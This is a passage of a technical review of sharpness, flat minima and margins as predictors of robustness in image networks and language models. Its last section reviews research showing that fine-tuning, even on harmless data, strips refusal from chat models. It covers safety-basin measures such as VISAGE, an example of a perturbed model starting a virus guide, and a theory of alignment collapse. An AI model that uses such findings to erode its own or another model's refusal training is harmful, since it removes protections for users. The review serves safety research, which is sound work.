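A higher learning rate led to flatter minima in both these networks and the CLIP models. It came with better accuracy on corrupted images in these networks, which were trained from scratch, but with lower robustness in the CLIP models, which already had useful features that they could lose in training.

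Varying the strength of SAM, which is the size of the weight change that training tries to withstand, showed no consistent relationship between flatness and accuracy on corrupted images. At the weakest setting, the ResNet was flatter than the unregularised one (sharpness of 22 against 35) and slightly more accurate on corrupted images (60.1% against 58.6%). At a setting 100 times as strong, sharpness was 4,876 and accuracy reached 68.5%. Doubling that strength reduced sharpness only to 4,156, but accuracy fell to 52.8%. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no level of sharpness that was best across architectures and datasets.

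The measure in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* has a similar problem with augmentation, but on clean images. Random crops and flips raised average sharpness from 2.51 to 4.33 but reduced the gap between training and test performance from 0.265 to 0.179. Among 20 runs with the same augmentation, however, the sharper ones tended to have larger gaps, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.73.

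### Noise added to the inputs

CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, but these studies don't report results for it separately. Andriushchenko and colleagues give one correlation across all corruptions, and Mason-Williams and colleagues average accuracy over every type and severity. Fog and blur alter an image very differently from independent noise in each pixel, so a pooled result can't show whether sharpness predicts accuracy under noise alone.

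The input margin has a stronger theoretical basis as a predictor here, because near a flat decision boundary it determines how often Gaussian noise of a given strength changes the classifier's answer. Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that networks with thicker boundaries did better on corrupted images is broadly consistent with this, but it also averages over many corruptions. A direct test would measure the accuracy of many networks on test images with several strengths of added noise, then compare how well margin and sharpness predict that accuracy.

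*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026), a particle physics study, used Gaussian noise and found the relationship that the flat-minimum argument predicts. Glowacki trained transformers with about 1.26 million weights to classify jets, the sprays of particles that a collision produces, by whether they came from gluons or W bosons. One version had ordinary training, and the other also had a penalty for giving different outputs to a jet and to the same jet as a moving observer would see it.

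Both versions classified about 94% of unaltered jets correctly, but the penalised network's largest Hessian eigenvalue was 8% of the other network's, and its Hessian trace was 12% of the other's. Glowacki then multiplied each particle's transverse momentum (its momentum across the beam) by 1 + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian and σ sets the strength of the noise. As σ increased, the flatter network's performance fell less.

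This comparison involves only two networks. Glowacki trained three with each method and used the one with the lowest validation loss from each set for the curvature and noise tests. A single pair is not enough to tell a general relationship from a coincidence. The penalty could also affect both curvature and noise sensitivity. It rewards a network for giving stable answers when the particles' momenta change, which could make the network less sensitive to noisy momenta whether or not the minimum also becomes flatter. Comparing networks with the same penalty but different curvature would help separate the two effects.

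### Noise in the training labels

Researchers also use "noise" to mean wrong labels on some training examples. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is label noise, while a grainy photograph correctly labelled "cat" is input noise. Experiments on label noise usually test the network on clean images, so they measure how well it learns from mislabelled examples rather than how well it classifies noisy images.

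*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* describes its label-noise experiment as a test under distribution shift. ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the training labels randomly corrupted. More label noise led to sharper networks and a stronger correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance. The measure may therefore help detect memorisation, but its success depends on the architecture. With clean labels, its rank correlation with the gap was 0.76 across 84 ResNet-18s but only 0.12 for VGG-16, another convolutional network.

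Label noise could shrink some input margins. To memorise a cat labelled "dog" among correctly labelled cats, a network has to fit a decision boundary between very similar pictures, which should leave some of those pictures close to the boundary. But the experiment didn't measure the margins or add noise to any test image, so it can't show that the sharper networks were less robust to input noise.

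Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on random labels, then measured their sharpness on the original, correctly labelled training set. Replacing all the labels raised relative sharpness, which doesn't depend on the correct label, from 33.7 to 47.1. Another measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, rose from 0.03 to 283. It combines the weights with the slope of the loss, which is steep wherever a network is confidently wrong, so much of the rise probably reflects wrong answers on the training set rather than greater curvature.

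### The curvature rate

Label noise has the opposite effect on a measure of how smoothly a network's output varies with its input. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) computes a function's derivatives with respect to its input, up to about the fourth, and fits a line to the logarithm of their size against derivative order. The slope of that line, λ, measures how fast the derivatives grow. Each differentiation of sin(5x) multiplies its size by 5, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.61. A λ of −3 means each derivative is about 5% as large as the one before. Because λ depends only on the function, rescaling the weights without changing the outputs doesn't affect it.

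Poschl trained convolutional networks on MNIST handwritten digits. Average λ was about −3.0 with correct labels, −3.9 with 20% of labels corrupted and −4.5 with 40%. Networks trained with more label noise had smoother functions (lower λ) and higher test error, and the correlation between λ and error was −0.91. Poschl attributes this to underfitting, meaning that the networks did not learn enough detail.

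In a second task, Two Moons, a network must separate two interlocking crescents of points. With correct labels, λ had no clear correlation with test error across 40 networks (−0.17, well within chance). With 30% label noise, λ kept rising after test error had stopped improving, which suggests that the networks were fitting the wrong labels. But a penalty that lowered λ from 1.59 to 0.94 barely changed test error, from 32.3% to 32.5%, so the extra curvature seems to have done little harm to accuracy on clean test points.

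The paper also contradicts itself about whether test error rises or falls with λ overall. It reports a slope of −0.285 between λ and test error for 120 Two Moons results pooled across levels of label noise, but describes this as higher error at higher λ. The negative sign fits its other figures better, since networks trained on correct labels had an average λ of 1.98 and an error of 3.4%, compared with about 1.6 and about 32% for those trained with 30% label noise.

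λ is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the units of the input. Storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the first derivative by 255, the second by 255², and so on. This lowers λ by ln 255, or about 5.5, without changing any prediction. Input scale could therefore explain why λ is around 1.5 to 2 on Two Moons and around −3 on MNIST. Poschl instead takes this difference as a sign that each task has its own natural curvature.

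A slow growth rate doesn't guarantee small derivatives, so λ may not predict input robustness better than sharpness in weight space does, even though λ describes how a network responds to changes in its input. Multiplying a function by 100, for example, makes every derivative 100 times as large but leaves λ the same. Poschl leaves robustness to future work, and the experiments with corrupted labels used only clean inputs.

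## Sharpness and margins in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The fifty BERT models in the previous section only sorted sentence pairs into classes, much as an image classifier sorts pictures. For models that write their own answers, "a small change to the input" and "a right answer" need new definitions.

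### What changes from images to text

A token can be replaced with another token but can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can add small amounts of noise to embeddings, but most of the resulting points don't correspond to any token. Input noise can therefore mean random numbers added to embeddings or small edits to the text, such as typos.

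A language model's output is a sequence, so errors can accumulate. If each token of a 200-token solution had a 0.1% chance of an error that ruined the solution, 18% of the solutions would fail. One model also handles many tasks, each with its own loss landscape and sharpness, so a weight change might ruin its ability to program while leaving its general knowledge intact.

Training lowers the cross-entropy of the next token, but users care whether the whole answer is right. Suppose the right token has a logit margin of 2 over the runner-up and all other tokens are negligible. If a weight change cuts the margin to 1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31, but a model that always picks the top token gives the same answer. The answer changes only when the margin drops below zero, at which point the loss is about 0.7. Task success can therefore stay constant while the loss climbs, then drop suddenly.

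### Basins in weight space

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They added Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation to every weight and ran four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse). They marked each answer as right or wrong or, for AdvBench, as safe or harmful.

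Scores stayed nearly constant up to some amount of noise and then collapsed. The researchers call the stable region a basin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 84% and the MMLU score at 76% for noise of up to 0.0015. The edge was more gradual in programming:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Programming score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 89% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
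| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

When the team measured next-token probabilities instead of correct answers, the landscape was smooth and had no basin. The threshold in picking the top token could explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold can't explain everything, because noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B worded a refusal differently but still refused. However, that example covers only one prompt, and it is also consistent with a threshold on the whole answer, since a grader accepts many wordings.

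The basin widened with model size across six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, lost performance smoothly and had no clear basin. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. This may simply be because the benchmarks are easier for larger models, which would give them larger logit margins. The researchers observed that easy benchmarks tend to have wider basins than hard ones.

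Like raw sharpness, the measure can change when weights are rescaled, even if the model's outputs don't, because it adds the same amount of noise to large and small weights. This makes basin widths hard to compare between model families.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a broad basin for basic language ability from basins for specific skills. They attribute the basic basin to pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and the skill basins to later training on mathematics, code and safety. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basic one, and the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower. Three models that also process images had their widest basins for reading text in pictures and narrower ones for reasoning and safety.

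The experiments on these models don't separate the effects of the two training stages, because the team tested only chat versions. Base models, which have had only pre-training, couldn't hold the conversations the benchmarks require. Differences between tasks could also explain the narrow basins, since a working program needs many correct tokens in a row, whereas a multiple-choice answer can need just one.

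The reported widths also conflict. One test showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. In the raw results, that score is constant only up to 0.001, and the model writes no correct programs at 0.006. The main calculations use a basin size of 0.003, but an appendix gives 0.03.

### Random and worst-case directions

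Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the most harmful direction, keeping the total length of the change the same as that of the random noise. Every model lost every capability at the smallest distance they plotted. It is unknown how much smaller a harmful change could be.

A model can be flat in nearly all directions and extremely sharp in one. Suppose a model has 10⁹ weights, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest are zero. In the quadratic approximation, a weight change of length 1 along the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 = 500. A random change of the same length has, on average, a billionth of its squared length in that direction, so the expected rise is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Random noise would have to be about 31,600 times as long to raise the loss by 500 on average.

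Random pixel noise rarely produces an adversarial image for the same geometric reason. The difference between a typical random direction and the worst one is much greater with a billion weights than with 3,072 pixel values, so testing a few random directions reveals almost nothing about the worst one.

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new loss, so its direction is neither random nor worst-case. Chen and colleagues measured three such directions in Qwen2.5-7B, each scaled to the same length as the random noise. The basin along the direction towards the developer's own long-context version was much like the basin along a random direction. It was narrower and sharper along the direction produced by one pass through Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers. The third direction showed that fine-tuning can be nearly worst-case for one capability and harmless to others. It came from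 ten training steps on harmful requests, and moving along it quickly destroyed refusal but left mathematics, programming and general knowledge intact.

### A bound on the damage from fine-tuning

Randomised smoothing certifies image classifiers by adding noise to pixels, but its mathematics also works for noise in weights. Let p be the average benchmark score of noisy copies of a model, with noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance t, noisy copies of the fine-tuned model score on average at least

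Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ)

The bound holds in any direction, so it covers fine-tuning by an attacker as well as by a well-meaning user. With σ = 0.003 and p = 90%, the values Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B's safety score, the guaranteed score is 61% at a distance of 0.003, 50% at 0.0038 and 2% at 0.01.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
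| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B | 26 |
| From the chat version to the long-context version | 152 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's version of it | 359 |
| Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

All seven distances are outside the guaranteed region, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Even the shortest is 24 times σ, so the guaranteed score there is practically zero.

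They add that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. Noise with σ = 0.003 in 7 billion weights has a length of about 251, and five of the seven changes are shorter than that. But the model can move that far only in a typical random direction, and a much shorter move in a steep direction could take it out of the basin. The noise is about 65,000 times as long as the largest change for which the bound still guarantees a score of 50%. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example of randomised smoothing, the ratio was 43.

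Widening the basin increases the guaranteed distance in proportion, but a guaranteed score of 50% at the Alpaca distance of 3.14 would require σ to be about 2.5, some 800 times its present value. The guarantee also applies only to noisy copies of the fine-tuned model. Users who want it have to add noise to the weights, which lowers the programming score by eight percentage points at σ = 0.003.

### Whether noise-resistant models forget less

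The basin could still predict damage from fine-tuning even if the bound is too loose to use. Chen and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning harms a model at most as much as random noise does because, unlike noise, it aims to improve the model. They tested this on small GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, pre-trained in six ways.

One way was ordinary training with AdamW, a version of Adam. Two used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and two used dropout, which here multiplies the network's internal signals by random noise. The sixth was the team's own method, GO, which works like SAM but uses random Gaussian noise instead of the most harmful weight change.

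The table gives the loss on text similar to the pre-training data. Noise moved the weights by about 394, and fine-tuning moved them by about 3.9.

| Pre-training method | Original loss | With random noise | Fine-tuned on web text | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 8.07 |
| SAM, weak | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.21 |
| SAM, strong | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, weak | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.72 |
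| Dropout, strong | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 5.18 |

Fine-tuning did far more damage than random noise over the same distance. In the AdamW model, fine-tuning on web text moved the weights by 0.56 and raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.51. Random noise 100 times as long raised it only to 3.07. The damage from random noise therefore isn't an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning of equal length, even when the fine-tuning data are ordinary web pages.

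The results also do not support the paper's claim of a strict correspondence between resistance to noise and resistance to forgetting. The model trained with weak dropout withstood noise much better than the AdamW model but forgot more after fine-tuning. Across the six models, Kendall's tau between the loss with noise and the loss after fine-tuning is 0.47 for web text and 0.33 for code.

GO is better evidence for a link. It flattens the landscape in random directions by design, and at these distances its model had the lowest loss after fine-tuning on each of the two datasets. In a longer pre-training run, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the GO model's loss from 2.97 to 3.37 and the AdamW model's from 2.94 to 3.49. This suggests that training against weight noise can reduce forgetting, at least in a small model.

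### From weight changes to token changes

Replacing every occurrence of one token in a prompt with another has the same effect as overwriting the first token's embedding with the second's. Chen and colleagues use this to extend their bound to changes in the prompt. The distance t becomes the combined length of the embedding changes, which must be below 0.0038 in the example above to guarantee a score of 50%.

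Few substitutions are that small. Each of Qwen2.5-7B's embeddings has 3,584 numbers, so a difference of only 0.001 in each gives a distance of 0.06, about 16 times the limit. Some pairs of tokens are close, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but the researchers say only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect. They describe the extension as a heuristic, and it excludes edits that change how the text divides into tokens, such as random capital letters.

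The paper also argues the reverse, that a model sensitive to weight changes in its first layer must be sensitive to input changes, because any change in that layer's output can also be produced by some change to the input. But the changed input is generally a weighted mixture of many tokens, which doesn't correspond to any text. The argument therefore applies to someone who can edit embeddings directly, but doesn't establish a weakness to real text.

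### Sharpness during pre-training

Batch size and learning rate affect how sharp a language model becomes. Small batches are linked to wide valleys, as described earlier, and Zhou and colleagues report two phases in the pre-training of models with 93 and 170 million weights.

Sharpness is very low before training and jumps after the first update. The largest Hessian eigenvalues then fall steeply as the landscape around the weights flattens. Kalra and colleagues observed the opposite trend, called progressive sharpening, in a model with 7 billion weights. The early peak helps explain why engineers start with a small learning rate and raise it gradually, a practice called warmup. When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled because the learning rate was too high for such a sharp landscape. Within a certain range, higher peak learning rates needed proportionally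 longer warmup.

Later in training, the noise in the gradients matters more. Zhou and colleagues model this with a noise level τ, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the long run, the probability of finding the model near minimum i is proportional to

exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / √det Hᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss there and det Hᵢ is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The first factor favours deep minima and the second favours flat ones.

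Suppose a model has one weight and two minima, a deep one with loss 1.00 and curvature 100 and a flat one with loss 1.05 and curvature 1. At τ = 0.01, the model is near the deep minimum 94% of the time. Cutting the batch size to a fifth would raise τ to 0.05 and reduce this to 21%.

The experiments agree with the formula. After 20,480 steps, models trained with batches of 0.49 million tokens were in wider, shallower valleys than those trained with batches of 7.8 million. Multiplying the batch size by 16 partway through training had almost the same effect on the loss as dividing the learning rate by 16, or as multiplying the batch size by four and dividing the learning rate by four. The theory assumes infinitely small steps and unlimited time, so it is only a rough guide to real training.

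Among these models, the sharper ones had lower validation loss, but they also tended to have larger batch sizes. Because the number of steps was fixed, the model with the largest batches trained on 16 times as much text as the one with the smallest. The comparison can't separate the effect of sharpness from that of the extra data, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the flat-minimum argument.

It is unclear whether longer training makes a model more resistant to weight changes. Chen and colleagues saw the basin of a GPT-2 model widen throughout pre-training and suggest that training for longer could protect it against later damage. But they also cite work by Springer and colleagues that links very long pre-training to lower resistance to random weight noise. The learning-rate schedule could matter, since lowering the learning rate late in training reduces τ, which, by the formula above,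 favours deeper minima over flatter ones.

### Predicting the result of fine-tuning

A measure of flatness could also help developers decide which fine-tuning runs are worth the cost. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 features to predict the benchmark score a model will have after fine-tuning. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps, and one of them is average-case sharpness at the end of the trial.

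The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B more than 1,300 times with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square prediction error on MMLU was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within three points.

Flatness was one of the two most influential features by SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. A high SHAP value means that the predictor uses a feature heavily, but removing that feature may barely reduce accuracy if another one carries similar information.

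Luo and colleagues don't report a test that removes flatness alone. The closest evidence comes from these reduced predictors:

| Information used | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| All ten trial-run features, including flatness | 3.38 |
| How fast the loss falls in the trial run | 3.33 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 |

The slope of the loss curve predicted the final score about as well as all ten trial-run features. Flatness and the other eight features therefore seem to add little beyond the slope unless the predictor also has information about the dataset. Feature selection stopped when removing any remaining feature would have raised the error by more than 0.01 points, which suggests only that removing flatness would raise the error by at least that much.

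In one case study, the predictor flagged a run as likely to fail, partly because of poor flatness. The researchers lowered the learning rate, changed other optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers from the data. The MMLU score then rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. Because they made all these changes at once, it's unclear whether greater flatness contributed. They also used the predictor for ordinary benchmark scores, so the study doesn't test whether flatness predicts robustness to noisy prompts.

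### How noise shifts the margin of an answer

For noisy prompts, a margin on the answer is a more direct measure of robustness than sharpness. If a model must reply with one of a few labels, the margin can be the logit of the right label minus the highest logit of any other label. The shift is the change in this margin caused by noise in the prompt. The answer stays right as long as the margin plus the shift is positive.

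Noise that averages to zero can still shift a unit's average output. A ReLU unit with input 0 outputs 0. If noise makes the input +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output is 1 or 0, so its average rises to 0.5. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) argue that such systematic shifts are a major cause of fragility.

Suppose an answer has a margin of 2, and noise shifts that margin with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average shift is zero, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a wrong answer to (0.3/2)², or 2.3%, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the average shift is −1.2, only 0.8 of the margin is left and the limit rises to (0.3/0.8)², or 14%. The clean margin is 2 in both cases, so it isn't enough to show which prompts are safe.

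The paper gives two bounds on how far noise can move one output of a network over m inputs, apart from a failure probability φ:

- smooth outputs: C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))
- other outputs: C + √(Vm/φ)

C bounds the average shift and V bounds the shift's variance. The input has n coordinates, the noise changes each by at most c, and γ is the Lipschitz constant. The researchers conclude that making a network smoother isn't enough when C is large. But if γ is defined using Euclidean distance, the output can't move by more than cγ√n, so a small enough γ also makes C small. The second bound is safer for language models, whose layers may have no finite Lipschitz constant, but it is loose. With m = 70 and φ = 0.05, it adds 37 standard deviations to the average shift.

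Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues tested base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks with noisy prompts. The noise either changed a prompt's format or altered its text with typos, markup and invisible or lookalike characters. For each task, they made 200 noisy versions of each of 200 prompts.

They then used a linear regression on the model's internal features to estimate how noise shifts the logits, and subtracted the estimate. This correction needs pairs of clean and noisy prompts but not the correct answers. They also certified a prompt if its margin exceeded the expected shift by enough for the model to answer at least 90% of noisy versions correctly. The table averages over tasks and gives losses and changes relative to the original accuracy. Its last two columns use Chebyshev's inequality.

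| Noise | Model | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts | Certified before correction | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Format | Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Format | Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Text | Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
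| Text | Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Text | Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Accuracy on noisy versions of certified prompts was nearly 100%, well above that for uncertified prompts. Within one model and task, a margin adjusted for the expected shift can therefore identify some prompts that withstand noise, but it misses many others. In tasks with several classes, it also generally requires knowing the right answer in advance.

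The accuracy losses are probably larger than users would see, because the team kept only tasks where noise lowered accuracy by more than 1%. For Llama with textual noise, the correction lowered accuracy on clean prompts by roughly as much as it raised it on noisy ones. The correction helps most when noisy prompts are common.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues found that the features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. With so few directions, a much larger part of a random movement points towards the decision boundary than in pixel space. This may explain why the losses are so large here, when random pixel noise has so little effect on an image classifier.

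Preliminary tests on written answers suggest that the shift begins early in the network. Textual noise lowered Qwen's score by 34.3 points on GSM8K and 35.9 points on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark. Correcting features at layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss on GSM8K and 83% on TriviaQA, but correcting them at layer 32 made both scores worse.

### A margin inside attention

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, define a margin that doesn't involve the answer. An attention layer averages values from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token. If those values differ widely, a small change to the current token can move the average a long way. When each embedding is a single number, the margin at a position is

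m = 1 − a·Var

where Var is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier values and a is the product of the query and key weights. The theory treats each embedding as the attention average plus random noise. A small change in that noise changes the embedding by 1/m times as much.

Suppose a = 0.25 and two earlier tokens get equal attention. If their values are 0 and 2, the variance is 1 and m is 0.75, so the embedding changes 1.33 times as much as the noise. If the values are 0 and 3.9, m is only 0.05 and the factor is about 20. If they are 0 and 4, m is zero and the factor is infinite. Agarwal and colleagues call the positions with the smallest margins support tokens, after the support vectors that determine the boundary of a classical large-margin classifier.

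The training method adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that grows as −ln m. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 for values of 0 and 2, and 3.0 for values of 0 and 3.9, so support tokens dominate the total. If a is negative, m is always at least 1 and so can never reach zero. Among 4,000 random sequences of five numbers, 15.3% violated the stability condition with a = 0.2, and none did with a = −0.2.

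Training with the penalty made language models more robust to input perturbations without lowering their accuracy on new data. The theory only partly explains this gain. A standard transformer adds the attention average to the current embedding, so in the one-number case its sensitivity is 1 + a·Var, which has no danger point for positive a. Lowering a·Var would still make the layer less sensitive, and that alone could account for the improvement. Testing whether m can also rank models trained without the penalty would require measuring both m and robustness in many such models.

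## Whether refusal survives changes to a model's weights

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can undo this. A developer who could measure this risk in advance would know which models to offer for fine-tuning. Several research groups have looked for such a measure in the shape of the landscape around a model's weights.

### How fine-tuning removes refusal

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can make a model stop refusing most harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat on ten such examples. Its compliance rate, the share of 520 AdvBench requests it failed to refuse, rose from 0.2% to 85.2%.

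Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After 200 training steps on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, it began to plan the robbery, but after 200 steps on GSM8K mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

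Fine-tuning eight chat models on five harmless datasets produced 138 versions, and compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. In the main set of LoRA runs, compliance rose this much in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly (another set of general instructions) and 15 of 21 on programming instructions. Mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusal intact, although the mathematics dataset, GSM8K, weakened it in OLMo-2-13B. Results differed by up to 26 points between runs that varied only in their random seed.

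One explanation is that a few harmless examples have gradients that happen to oppose refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal. Llama-3.1's compliance rate still rose from 6% to 53% or 67%, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. Avoiding conflicting examples therefore reduces the loss of refusal but doesn't prevent it.

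A measurement of the original model has the same value whether the user later fine-tunes it on Alpaca or GSM8K, so at best it can rank models by how vulnerable they are to a given kind of fine-tuning.

### Drawing a safety landscape

Peng and colleagues drew a landscape of refusals instead of losses:

1. Draw a random direction, with one Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Rescale each layer's part of the direction to the length of that layer's weights.
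3. Add α times this direction to the weights, for about 20 values of α from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Give each altered model 80 harmful requests and record its compliance rate.

An α of 0.1 therefore changes each layer by a tenth of its length. In all four models they tested, the compliance rate stayed low near the original weights and then rose abruptly. They named the region of low compliance the safety basin, and it was wider in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. They considered this shape unique to safety because LLaMA2's scores in three school and university subjects changed more gradually, but Chen and colleagues later found basins for other capabilities too.

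The scoring looked for typical refusal phrases and counted every other answer as compliance. At α = 0.5 and −0.5, LLaMA2 wrote strings of unrelated words, which counted as compliance, so the high compliance rates at the edges partly reflect a broken model. But refusal can also fail while the model still writes fluently. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2 solved an arithmetic problem correctly and began a guide to making computer viruses. At α = +0.25 in the same direction, it still refused. Scoring with LLaMAGuard 2, a separate classifier of harmful answers, also showed a basin.

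### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE:

average of (100 − compliance rate in %), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

Peng and colleagues average their score over three random directions and leave out altered models with a compliance rate of 100%. This exclusion makes the score a measure of the basin's depth rather than its width. For example, a model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and complies with everything beyond it scores 100, and so does a model that switches at α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

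The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation:

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | none exists | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Peng and colleagues rank the models in the order shown, using each model's default prompt except for LLaMA3, which gets LLaMA2's. Vicuna overtakes Mistral if all four models have the same prompt or no prompt. Elsewhere the paper gives Vicuna's default score as 73.3, and the difference between the two reported scores is larger than the gap between LLaMA2 and Mistral.

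The test of whether VISAGE predicts vulnerability used only two of the four models, each fine-tuned on harmful data. The table gives compliance rates on the 520 requests.

| Harmful training examples | LLaMA2 (higher VISAGE) | Vicuna (lower VISAGE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

VISAGE ordered the two models correctly, but with only one pair to order, a coin toss would have been right half the time. Repeating the comparison with more training examples doesn't add another pair. The original compliance rates give the same order and take much less work to measure. Even a correct ranking of all four models would have happened by chance one time in 24. The difference between the two models also has little practical value, since ten examples were enough to break refusal in both.

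Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of fine-tuning. Training on 100 harmful examples took LLaMA2 out of the basin, whereas adding 100 safe examples kept it inside. The plot illustrates the loss of refusal but doesn't explain it, because it runs through the fine-tuned models themselves, and any model that has stopped refusing lies outside the basin by definition.

Later work has used the score without settling whether it predicts robustness. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes models with higher VISAGE as needing more harmful data to break, but Peng and colleagues' only support for that claim is the pair above. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues computed VISAGE for four fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The scores were 21.1, 28.8, 32.1 and 56.1, and the harmful response rates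 before any perturbation were 24.7%, 19.3%, 3.4% and 1.5%, respectively. Both measures rank the versions in the same order, so VISAGE may add little to an ordinary refusal test. Bach and colleagues didn't fine-tune the four versions again to see which broke first.

### The alignment-collapse theory

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning on an unrelated task damages refusal. The theory uses the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. If the original model gives the desired refusals exactly the right probabilities, a small weight change δ raises the loss on those refusals by about ½δᵀFδ, with F serving as the Hessian.

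The theory predicts collapse when three conditions hold:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all the curvature in F lies in a few directions.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning step hardly moves the weights in those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps towards them.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when its first step does not. Let the refusal loss be 50y², so that refusal depends only on y, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + 0.2xy. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the fine-tuning loss has a slope of −1 in x and 0 in y, so the first step changes only x and leaves the refusal loss unchanged. But the slope in y is 0.2x, so once x has grown, training pushes y away from zero and the refusal loss rises.

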